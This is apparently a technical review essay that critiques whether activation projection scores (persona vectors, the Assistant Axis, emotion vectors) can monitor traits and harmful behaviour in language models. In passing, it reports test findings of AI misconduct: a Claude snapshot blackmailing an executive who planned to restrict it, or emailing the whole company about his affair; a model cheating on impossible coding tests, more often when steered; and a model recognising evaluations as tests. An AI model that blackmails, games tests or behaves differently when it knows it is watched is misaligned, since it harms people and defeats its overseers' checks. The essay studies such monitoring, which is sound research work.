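Lu and colleagues produced the fullest evidence, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Another model wrote five system prompts for each role, and the target model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted these replies by how fully they played the role. The target model also gave 1,200 replies as the default assistant. The Assistant Axis points from the roles towards the default assistant, so a high projection means that the activations resemble the default assistant's.

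The axis seems to reflect something these models have in common. The main axis of variation among the role vectors had a similarity above 0.71 to the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of every model. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other, and the positions of the roles correlated above 0.92 between any two models. But each role's position is an average over many replies. In 18,777 replies from a chat dataset, all the persona components together explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably has to do with content and syntax, which anyone scoring a single reply has to take into account.

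To see how conversations move a model along the axis, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI. The target models had no system prompt. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the conversations and projected the average onto the axis. The projections stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing but fell far lower in therapy and philosophy. This happened with all three target models and simulated users. However, these results include only projection scores, with no ratings of the replies to compare them with.

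Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the projection score of the reply. They turned about 15,000 messages per target model into vectors with a small, separate embedding model and fitted a linear regression. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the score changed from the previous reply. Low scores followed demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experience, requests for a particular literary voice, and emotional disclosures. High scores followed technical questions, how-to questions, editing requests, and small, well-defined tasks.

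This result makes the word "drift" a little misleading, since a reply's position depends more on the last message than on the model's earlier position. It also limits what the score can add, because a program without access to the target model's activations can predict more than half of the variation in the scores from one user message. The remaining 23 to 47% could be information about the particular reply or noise.

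In one of their case studies, score and behaviour changed together within a conversation. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection started far from the assistant's range. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, until it was back in the usual range. At that point Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical information before. The researchers selected this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often behaviour recovers when the score does.

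### Do low scores forecast harmful replies?

Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, giving 2,750 first turns per model, and scored the model's answers. They then followed each first turn with 440 different harmful questions, each in a separate continuation. One such question asked for ransomware strategies. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the second reply was harmful. On 200 replies from a related experiment, its verdicts had agreed with a human's 91.6% of the time.

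Across the three models, a first turn's projection correlated with its rate of harmful second replies at −0.39 to −0.52, so lower projections went with more harm. The projection accounted for 15 to 27% of the variance in the rates. It would predict whether a single reply is harmful less well than this, because a rate over 440 questions is much less noisy than one reply.

The researchers predicted the model's behavior from a score computed on an answer to an unrelated, harmless question. This strengthens the design, because the score can't simply have picked up harmful content in the text.

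Projections also predicted harm better near the assistant end of the axis, where first turns very rarely led to harmful replies. Far from that end, the outcome depended on the role. The angel and demon roles lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A high projection therefore suggests that harmful replies are unlikely, but the axis is a poor measure of harmfulness because a low projection shows only that the model has left its usual persona.

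The angel and the demon also show why the score may add little to the prompt. The role prompt influences the first reply, and it is still in the conversation when the harmful question arrives, so it can produce a correlation between the two turns by itself. Suppose a judge reads only the role prompt and rates how much harm to expect. Write s for the projection score, b for the behaviour and p for this rating. The correlation between score and behaviour that remains once the rating is known is the partial correlation

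r(s,b | p) = (r_sb − r_sp·r_bp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_bp²))

If we take 0.45 as the correlation between score and behaviour, ignoring signs, and assume that the score correlates at 0.8 with the rating, then whether the score adds anything to the rating depends on how strongly the rating correlates with behaviour. If that correlation is 0.6, the partial correlation between score and behaviour is −0.06 and the score adds nothing, but if it is only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.37 and the score adds a good deal. The reported correlation is compatible with both cases. Since each role has ten first turns, the data could be used to check the within-condition correlation, meaning whether the score still predicts harm among first turns with the same role.

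### Separating the text from the conditions that produced it

A reply's score depends on its words and on everything else that shapes the activations, such as a prompt still in the context, a steering push, or weights that fine-tuning has changed. Let s(c, x) be the score of reply x when the model processes it under conditions c. If the conditions change to c′ and the model now writes x′, the change in score has two parts:

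s(c′, x′) − s(c, x) = [s(c′, x′) − s(c, x′)] + [s(c, x′) − s(c, x)]

Only the conditions change in the first bracket, and only the reply changes in the second. Suppose a prompt asking for flattery raises the score from −1 to 2, and the flattering reply scores 1.5 when the model processes it without that prompt. The words then account for 2.5 of the 3 points and the prompt in the context for 0.5. A reader comparing the two replies could in principle detect what produced the 2.5 points, because only the 0.5 comes from something outside the reply.

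Steering itself raises the projection, so steered replies must be scored on the unsteered model. In an experiment posted on a web forum, researchers computed a persona vector for "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and steered the model with it. They then fed the finished replies to the unmodified model, averaged the layer 20 activations over each reply, and projected them onto the vector. Both the steered replies and replies to prompts that asked for evil had projections well above those of ordinary replies. The judge gave the steered replies an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100.

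So steering had changed the text in a way that also moved the unmodified model's activations along the vector. This is better evidence than a score computed during steering, but the judge rated the steered replies at 93, so a reader would hardly need a probe to notice the trait. The same experiment also produced a clear false alarm when a prompt asked for replies that were dreadful but not evil. Their projections were about as high as those of the steered replies, although their average judge score was only 18.71. For sycophancy, a prompt for warm but not sycophantic replies also kept the projections high, while the judge score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. This is an informal test of one small model, and the prompts for the false alarms were more detailed than those used to compute the vectors. Even so, it shows that a projection score can detect the trait in steered replies and still be badly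 wrong about it in other replies.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made a similar check with prompts instead of steering. They computed probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each probe comes from replies to 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as one for a happy assistant and one for a sad one. They divided each entry of the difference of means by its variance within the two groups, which gives the Fisher discriminant for entries that don't covary. In Gemma 3, one entry accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Without the division, the separation between a concept's two poles, such as happy and sad texts, collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers. This dominant entry may also explain why Sadeghi and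 Becker found that Gemma's difference of means worked so poorly as a probe.

On 40 short test texts per concept, the probes separated the two poles by 1.54 to 6.29 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest value corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that these figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose each probe's layer on the same texts.

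The more demanding check used 100 conversation turns per model. At each turn, the researchers added an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible" to the user's message and had the model write a new reply. They deleted the instruction before scoring the reply, so only the reply's text could raise or lower the score. Replies written for the high pole (happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive) scored higher than replies written for the opposite pole in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly higher in 31. The exception was interest in Qwen, where the gap was only 0.21 standard deviations. This is good evidence that projection scores detect these traits in models of the size used in persona-vector research. But the replies were deliberately exaggerated, and the check covers only the part of the score that reflects the text, which a reader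 could judge instead.

The reputation of persona vectors as monitoring tools rests on 2025 work by Chen and colleagues. According to Lu and colleagues, that work showed that persona vectors can detect behavioural shifts caused by fine-tuning. Martorell and Bianchi describe the vectors as a way to monitor and control such shifts during both deployment and fine-tuning. Neither summary gives a correlation, an error rate or the unit over which one was computed, so they don't establish how accurate the vectors are.

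If researchers compare the projection scores of the original and fine-tuned models on each model's own replies, a difference may come entirely from the words, and a judge reading the replies could find it too. If they run the same fixed replies through both models, a difference must come from the changed weights, and a judge couldn't detect it from the text. That difference still might not concern the trait, since fine-tuning can shift all activations along a direction for unrelated reasons. Scoring prompts can be useful even if the score contains no information beyond what is in the prompt, because the score is available before the model writes anything and can remove the need to generate and judge a reply.

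### What models report about themselves

Martorell and Bianchi built their probes to test another measure, the numbers that models give when asked about their own states. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, which yielded 8,000 replies. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the questions would not appear in later turns. They computed the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

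They compared each rating with the average score over the reply before the question, and with the score at the token from which the model produces its answer. Each association in the table is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the score, after removing the trend over the conversation. The values in the second column are medians over the models, and the others are means.

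| Concept | Gap between instructed replies (SD) | Change in score, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | Association before the question | Association after the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | 3.1 | −0.63 | +0.70 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 2.2 | −0.51 | +0.86 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 6.7 | −0.33 | +0.46 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 2.0 | +0.64 | +0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

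As a conversation went on, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused, while their projection scores for all three fell. On individual turns, the ratings were almost unrelated to the scores of the preceding replies. Averaged over all 32 combinations, the score before the question explained 1.0% of the variance in the ratings, and the score after it explained 8.4%.

The better agreement after the question is only limited evidence that the probes measure their own concepts. Asking the question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. The score after the question also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. The rating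 was most closely associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

When the ratings and projection scores disagree, either could be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings, with some good reasons. Ratings of the four states rise and fall together, although the scores for those states don't. A model's rating of itself is also nearly as closely associated with its rating of the user as with its rating of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings matched the score before the question no better than smaller models' ratings did.

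However, noisy probes could also explain the weak associations with the ratings. The scores of the instructed replies that validated the probes lie several standard deviations apart, measured by the spread among ordinary replies. A probe could separate such extremes perfectly and still give mostly noise within the ordinary range. Having a judge rate the happiness of the ordinary replies would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the validation used only steering and instructed replies. The researchers concede that their probes may measure the affect a reply expresses instead of a state behind it, which would not be a problem for someone who wants to score texts.

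### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of scores with behaviour, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. Unrelated attributes sometimes affected the scores, so the researchers also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

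One of their tests changes the meaning of a message while keeping its wording almost the same. A user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose, and the difference was marked just before the model's reply. A probe that responded only to emotional words would have given both messages about the same score, since both are cheerful. But the test varies how alarming the situation is, and the researchers don't compare the scores with a rating of how much fear the replies expressed.

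The researchers measured behaviour directly in a test of preferences. The model chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into a chess-style rating of each activity. They separately asked the model how it would feel about each activity and computed the emotion scores on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" score correlated with the preference rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. These correlations are strong, but the activities range from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. Anyone could rank them reasonably well by reading the list, and a simple rating of how pleasant or decent each activity sounds might correlate with the model's preferences as strongly as the emotion scores do.

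The correlation also appeared in at least one other model. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this part of the work with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to the accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, the scores for 139 of the 171 emotions had an absolute correlation with preferences above 0.3. Many of the emotions are near-synonyms, so these are not 139 independent confirmations. The steering results differed between the models. In Claude, vectors whose scores were higher for preferred activities also raised the preference for an activity when the researchers added them, with a correlation of 0.85 over 35 emotions. In Llama, the correlation was stronger but negative, at −0.962. Unless this is due to a coding mistake, a direction can correctly measure a preference and still shift it the wrong way when added.

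Other replications compare the emotion vectors with each other, which gives only weak evidence about behaviour. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the main axis among the vectors correlated with pleasantness at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. In Gemma the pattern was strong in early layers and collapsed in later ones, so a layer that worked in one model may be useless in another. *The Geometry of Yes* reports the same clusters of similar emotions in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Sofroniew and colleagues think a simple embedding of their stories might show a similar structure.

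They also tested how well a score at one token predicts scores in the reply. For eight prompts, scores just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with average scores over its first 20 tokens, while scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.59. Martorell and Bianchi made a similar comparison across replies for each of their probes and found median correlations of only 0.32 to 0.45 between the start of a reply and the whole of it. The figure for Claude may be higher because it seems to pool many emotions, so getting the general mix of emotions right would be enough to raise it. Both studies correlated scores with other scores, which shows that a reading is stable from one token to the next but not that it matches the behaviour.

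In Claude, scores just before the reply were only weakly related to the user's emotions. In prompts where the user's feelings should differ from the model's, these scores correlated at only 0.11 with scores at the end of the user's message. An informal replication with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct found a correlation of 0.63, so in that model, a score used to predict the tone of a reply may largely reflect the tone of the user's message.

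In Claude, the scores also reflect the emotion relevant at the moment rather than a character's mood over time. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to build a probe for lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, it identified the right emotion 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Despite this accuracy, when they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

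The most serious behaviour compared with projection scores was blackmail. In the test, the model is a company's email assistant and learns of an affair by an executive who is about to restrict it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. They used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The model blackmailed more often in versions with higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores. The paper describes the correlation as imperfect and gives no coefficient. With only six versions, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

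A score computed on the prompt is the same for all 50 runs of a version, so it can rank the versions by risk but can't show which runs will end in blackmail. The average score over a reply can differ between runs, but the reply usually already contains the plan. A few runs with unusually low "calm" scores didn't count as blackmail, but in them the model had taken the more extreme step of emailing the whole company about the affair. In those runs, the score was a better indicator of harmful behavior than the "blackmail" label, although a person reading the email would have noticed the behavior too.

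The researchers also looked at which passages within individual replies scored highly. In replies to users with delusional beliefs, the "loving" score was high where the model affirmed the user's experience and dropped where it began to push back. This fits the forum experiment, in which warmth without much sycophancy was enough to keep the sycophancy score high. However, this evidence comes from selected transcripts and doesn't include a count of how often high "loving" scores occur in replies that are both kind and completely honest.

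The best reason to think a score could reveal something the text doesn't comes from a steering experiment. On a coding task with tests that no honest solution could pass, the unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs. When steered slightly along the "desperate" vector, it cheated in 100%, yet Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear sign of desperation in the transcript they examined, so someone judging its tone would have missed the cause. For unsteered runs, the evidence on this task is a single transcript, in which the "desperate" score rose as solutions failed and fell once a cheating solution had passed. To show that the score adds information to the text, researchers would need many unsteered runs that read alike until the model decides whether to cheat, and would have to find that it cheats more often in the runs with higher scores.

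## Does a higher score mean a stronger trait?

For persona vectors, nobody seems to have properly tested whether a higher projection score means a stronger trait. The evidence that the scores detect traits is fairly good, but most of it compares texts at opposite extremes. In the best test on graded texts, which was about sentiment, projections ranked sentences almost as well as an additional human reader would have.

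### Ranking and equal intervals

Write t for how strongly a text expresses the trait and s for its score. Detection needs only a cutoff between texts with the trait and texts without it. Ranking needs the score to rise whenever the trait gets stronger, at least on average:

if t(A) > t(B), then s(A) > s(B)

Any rising curve meets this condition. For equal intervals, the curve must be a straight line, s = a + bt with b > 0, so that each extra point of score represents the same increase in the trait everywhere on the scale.

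Suppose five texts have these scores:

| Judge score | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | −3 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

The projections rank the texts in the same order as the judge scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.97. But going from 25 to 50 on the judge's scale raises the projection five times as much as going from 0 to 25. If fine-tuning moved one model's replies from 0 to 25 and another's from 25 to 50, a researcher who looked only at projections would conclude that the second model had changed five times as much. Average projections can also mislead. A pair of replies with judge scores of 0 and 75 has the same average score as a pair with 25 and 50, but the average projection is −0.25 for the first pair and −1.25 for the second.

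A ranking is enough to discard the most sycophantic 5% of a training set, but averaging scores or comparing the sizes of two changes also requires that equal differences in score correspond to roughly equal differences in the trait. Lu and colleagues, for example, averaged scores when they tracked a model's position along the Assistant Axis.

The judge's scale may not have equal intervals either. The step from 10 to 20 could reflect a smaller difference in sycophancy than the step from 80 to 90. A linear relationship between projections and judge scores therefore shows only that the two scales agree.

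### A correlation of 0.90 without any grading

Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of replies to two prompts, one that asks for flattery and one that asks for candour. The flattering replies have an average judge score of 80 and an average projection of 8. The candid replies average 20 and 2, respectively. Within each group, the standard deviation is 10 for judge scores and 1 for projections, and the two measures are unrelated.

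The overall averages are 50 and 5, so each group lies 30 judge points and 3 projection points away from them. This contributes 30 × 3 = 90 to the covariance. Replies within a group contribute r_w × 10 × 1, where r_w is the within-condition correlation. The total variances are 30² + 10² = 1,000 for the judge and 3² + 1² = 10 for the projection. The pooled correlation, computed over all the replies together, is then

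r = (90 + 10r_w) / √(1,000 × 10) = 0.90 + 0.10r_w

With r_w = 0, the pooled correlation is 0.90, although the projection contains no information about which of two flattering replies is more flattering. The pooled correlation can only range from 0.80, if the ranking within each group is perfectly reversed, to 1.00, if it is perfect. A pooled correlation of 0.85 in this design would mean that the score tends to get the order within each group backwards, even though a researcher would probably be pleased with that result.

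Switching to a rank correlation doesn't solve the problem. In this example the rank correlation is 0.75, and the projection correctly orders 75% of randomly chosen pairs of replies. Half of these pairs contain replies from different groups, and the projection orders nearly all of them correctly, but it does no better than chance on pairs from the same group.

The within-condition correlation avoids this, but a low value doesn't prove that the projection score is bad. Replies to the same prompt may differ so little in the trait that much of the variation in their judge scores is noise. If half the variance in judge scores is noise, even a projection score that measures the trait perfectly can reach a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If nine tenths is noise, the limit is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A fair benchmark is how well a second judge agrees with the first on the same replies.

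### What contrast sets leave out

Researchers build contrast sets from extremes on purpose. Lu and colleagues, when computing vectors for 240 traits, kept a trait only if enough prompt pairs produced judge scores at least 50 points apart. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the encouraging prompt that the judge rated above 50 and responses to the opposite prompt that it rated below 50.

This gives clean groups, but the difference of means depends only on the two group averages. Shuffling the judge scores among the responses within each group would not change the vector. So if projections do rank texts by degree, it is because the model's activations happen to be ordered that way.

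No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a within-condition correlation for a persona vector, although an appendix may contain one. Tests on texts of graded intensity are nearly as rare. Karny and colleagues came close to such a test with five-level system prompts, but they used those prompts to choose a layer, so a good fit at that layer is partly a result of the choice. Their scores also describe the prompts rather than the replies.

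*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) shows how researchers could produce better material. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt sets one trait to one of ten levels, from 0 to 90 on a 100-point scale, and holds the other four at 50. The model fills in two standard personality questionnaires, and the correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score measures how well the prompts worked.

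A researcher could test a projection score on replies written under such prompts if they deleted the prompt before scoring and had a judge rate the replies.

### A test on graded sentences

The most informative test comes from literary studies. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) scored the sentiment of single sentences by projection. Their main corpus has 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poems, which at least two readers had rated from 1 to 9. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 204 sentences rated 7 or more and 168 rated 3 or less, then tested it on all the other sentences. By their figures, roughly nine tenths of the test sentences had ratings between 3 and 7, so a direction that could only tell very positive from very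 negative would have done badly.

The projections had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average human rating. Within genres, the correlation ranged from 0.62 for the prose to 0.70 for the poems, so differences between genres can't explain it. The researchers applied the same direction to EmoBank, a collection of 8,870 sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers and other sources, each rated by ten people. The correlation there was 0.67 overall and 0.52 to 0.66 within genres.

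Lyngbaek and colleagues point out that the projection matched or exceeded the agreement between human raters, which was 0.63 on the main corpus. The comparison flatters the projection a little, because an average over raters is less noisy than a single rater. If any two raters correlate at 0.63, one more rater would correlate with the average of two at about

0.63 / √((1 + 0.63)/2) = 0.70

The projection's 0.66 is slightly below this, but still good for a vector computed from 372 sentences. Two tools that add up the sentiment of individual words scored lower, at 0.49 and 0.50.

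They also converted an ordinary sentiment classifier's labels and confidence into numerical scores, which clustered heavily around three values, for negative, neutral and positive. These scores still had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings on the main corpus and 0.65 on EmoBank, only 0.02 below the projection. A score that mostly sorts sentences into three groups can therefore correlate with human ratings almost as well as a continuous one, and the difference is only visible when the scores are plotted.

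It's hard to say how far these results carry over to persona vectors. The activations came from a small model trained to judge whether sentences are similar, not from the residual stream of a chat model. Sentiment may also be easier to grade than sycophancy, since words like "lovely" and "dreadful" express degrees of it. Rank correlations also can't show whether equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in sentiment.

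### Turning a projection into a rating

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, go further and convert projections into ratings from 0 to 100. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), estimates how strongly a model expresses a Big Five trait under a neutral prompt. It has five steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that discourages it, and a neutral prompt.
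2. A judge model rates the promoted and discouraged answers. The average ratings, J₊ and J₋, are the anchors. The judge doesn't rate the neutral answers.
3. The researcher computes the persona vector v from the promoted and discouraged answers. A second vector, n, is the average activation over the neutral answers minus the average over the discouraged ones.
4. The position of the neutral answers between the anchors is c = (n·v)/(v·v). If c comes out below 0 or above 1, the researcher clips it, which means replacing it with 0 or 1.
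5. The rating is J₋ + c(J₊ − J₋).

The value c is the distance between the neutral and discouraged answers' projection scores, divided by the distance between the promoted and discouraged answers' scores. Suppose the discouraged answers project at 2, the neutral answers at 5 and the promoted answers at 10. Then c = (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375. If the judge's anchors are 10 and 90, the rating is 10 + 0.375 × 80 = 40.

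Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared it with two self-rating questionnaires and with direct ratings, where a judge scores the models' free answers. They ran every method with ten versions of the questions and ten versions of the role-play instructions. PVNI's ratings had the smallest standard deviation in all 30 combinations of model, trait and type of variation. The table shows the average rating and standard deviation over the ten versions of the questions, for the two traits that varied most under PVNI.

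| Trait and model | Self-rating (IPIP-NEO-120) | Direct rating by the judge | PVNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Extraversion, Llama 3 8B | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Extraversion, Mistral 7B | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |
| Neuroticism, Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |
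| Neuroticism, Mistral 7B | 24.0 ± 8.3 | 15.2 ± 5.0 | 35.2 ± 1.4 |

PVNI's scores are clearly more stable, but that doesn't make them valid, since a method that gave every model a 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. In the table, the judge's average direct ratings put Qwen as the most extraverted of the three models and Mistral as the least, while PVNI gives the reverse order. The direct ratings of Mistral vary so much that its place just below Llama means little, but the 22-point gap between Qwen and Mistral is probably not just noise. At most one of the two orders can be right, and PVNI's small standard deviations are no evidence that its order is the right one. Ma and colleagues say their main claim is that PVNI lowers variance, not that its scale is correctly calibrated.

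### Where the interpolation can go wrong

PVNI assumes that judge scores rise linearly with the projection between the two anchors. A line fits any two points, so the anchors alone can't confirm this. If the judge scores followed a gentle S-curve through the same anchors, the correct score for the neutral answers in the example would be 37 instead of 40, a small difference. But if the scores stayed near 10 until the projection passed 6 and then jumped to 90, the correct score would be 10, while PVNI would still give 40. Having the judge rate the neutral answers would show whether 40 is right.

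To justify the straight line, Ma and colleagues assume local linearity. A small displacement δ from a typical activation h changes a trait function g according to

g(h + δ) = g(h) + a(δ·v̂) + error, with |error| ≤ L‖δ‖²

where a and L are constants and δ must stay below some maximum length. The permitted error grows with the square of the distance. In the example, a is 10 judge points per unit of projection. If L were 0.5, the error over one unit could be at most 0.5 points, against an effect of 10. Over the full 8 units between the anchors, it could be 32 points against an effect of 80, if the assumption reaches that far at all. Their first lemma, that persona vectors act as approximately linear amplifiers, doesn't help much, because its formula is nearly identical to one of the assumptions behind it.

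Clipping causes a different problem because it removes any variation beyond an anchor. With the anchors in the example, neutral projections of 10, 12 and 30 would all give a rating of 90, the judge's average rating of the promoted answers. This can also make the method look more stable. Ma and colleagues don't report how often clipping happened, but it is most likely to have affected the agreeableness ratings, which lie between 93 and 96 for all three models.

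The rating also depends on the judge and the prompts used to set the anchors. A judge that gave the discouraged answers 30 instead of 10 would raise the neutral rating in the example from 40 to 52.5, without any change in the activations. A more emphatic promoting prompt could lower it. If such a prompt raised the promoted projection from 10 to 14, but the judge's score rose only from 90 to 95 because it was already near the top of the scale, c would be 3/12 = 0.25 and the rating about 31 for the same neutral answers. Comparing models is therefore risky, because a prompt may affect one model more than another. This might be partly why PVNI and the direct ratings disagree about extraversion.

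Ma and colleagues also concede that the neutral answers may not lie on the line between the anchors. In the example, the neutral answers' projection is 3 units above that of the discouraged answers. If the average neutral activation is 5 units from the discouraged average, it lies 4 units off the line (3² + 4² = 5²), which is more than the 3 units between them along the line. PVNI would give the same rating if the neutral average lay exactly on the line.

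Even if none of these problems occurred, PVNI would not show that a projection can rank individual answers, because it scores a model's average over many answers.

### Is intensity a length?

The straight line would make more sense if models represented the intensity of a trait as length along a direction. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described this idea in July 2024 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread and called it "intensity as scaling". The stronger a feature is, the larger the multiple of its direction in the activation. In his example, when a text seems to be about Monday but is ambiguous, the activation contains a smaller multiple of the Monday direction. He paired this idea with "composition as addition", in which a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.

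That example is about certainty, and Olah's definition allows length to represent the model's confidence that a feature is present, rather than the feature's intensity. A reply with one plain compliment is clearly flattering, but only mildly. An analysis that bends each of its conclusions towards the user's opinion may be highly sycophantic but hard to recognise. If length represents confidence, the compliment could get the higher trait score.

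Statistics gives some reason to expect confidence. If activations in both groups of a contrast set follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, then

log(P(trait | h) / P(no trait | h)) = w·h + constant, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here w is the Fisher discriminant. Its score is a measure of detection, or how sure one should be that a text belongs to the trait group.

The definition also allows features that span several dimensions, and a single projection may miss part of such a feature's intensity. Suppose flattery and giving in to the user's mistakes were two dimensions of sycophancy. Texts at (5, 0) and (3, 4) would be equally sycophantic, since both vectors have length 5, but they would score 5 and 3 on the flattery axis.

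Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a counterexample to intensity as scaling. He trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on the length at which he adds it. Increasing the length therefore changes the behaviour instead of strengthening it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which contradicts composition as addition.

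Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until the model produces the desired outputs. Because a vector has so many entries to adjust, this method may be able to find one for almost any odd pattern of behaviour. Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that such vectors are unnatural and so reveal little about a difference of means. He argues that a difference of means is no more natural, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are strange too, and he notes that trained vectors steer better. He challenges critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

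One option is to call a push natural if it moves the activation to a region where activations from ordinary texts also fall. A difference of means runs between two such regions, but a trained vector may move the activation outside any of them. We would need an experiment to find out whether this definition excludes Hewitt's direction. Even a push along the difference of means might not qualify if it stops halfway, because there may be no texts with activations there.

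Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and ordinary trait vectors can be nearly linear over a modest range. *PERSONA* (2026) reports steering towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rated the trait as stronger with each increase, though much stronger steering can weaken a trait again.

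All these experiments test steering, so they bear on projection scores only indirectly. Hewitt's result depends on how a model's later layers respond to an altered activation, while a projection score depends on where the earlier layers place an ordinary text along the direction. The earlier layers could order texts by how sycophantic they are even if the later layers responded to strong steering in the same direction with some other behavior. A vector could also make a model steadily more sycophantic as steering strength increases, yet give mildly and strongly sycophantic texts the same score.

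## What besides the trait can move the score?

Even when a projection score has a high AUROC, attributes other than the trait can move it. Any attribute that differs systematically between the two sides of a contrast set becomes part of the direction, so it can move the score by itself. A second trait can also move the score if the model represents the two traits along overlapping directions.

### How a nuisance gets into the direction

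Suppose that a text with the trait has an extra vector u in its activation, and that a text with some nuisance, such as a formal style, has an extra vector n. In the contrast set, a share ρ of the texts with the trait are formal, and a share 1 − ρ of the texts without it are. The two groups then differ in their average formality by ρ − (1 − ρ), so the difference of means is

v = u + (2ρ − 1)n

If ρ = 0.5, formality is equally common on both sides and cancels out. If ρ = 0.9, v contains 80% of n. If ρ = 1, v contains all of n, and the contrast set cannot separate the trait from formality because the two always occur together.

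Contrast sets for persona vectors may often come close to ρ = 1, because all the replies with the trait come from one kind of prompt and all the replies without it come from the opposite kind. If a prompt that asks for flattery also makes the model write longer replies with more exclamation marks, nearly every flattering reply will have both features.

### Why a perfect AUROC can hide it

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein shows with two artificial scores that the AUROC can't reveal this problem. Let T be 1 for texts with the trait and 0 for the rest, let N be the same for the nuisance, and compare

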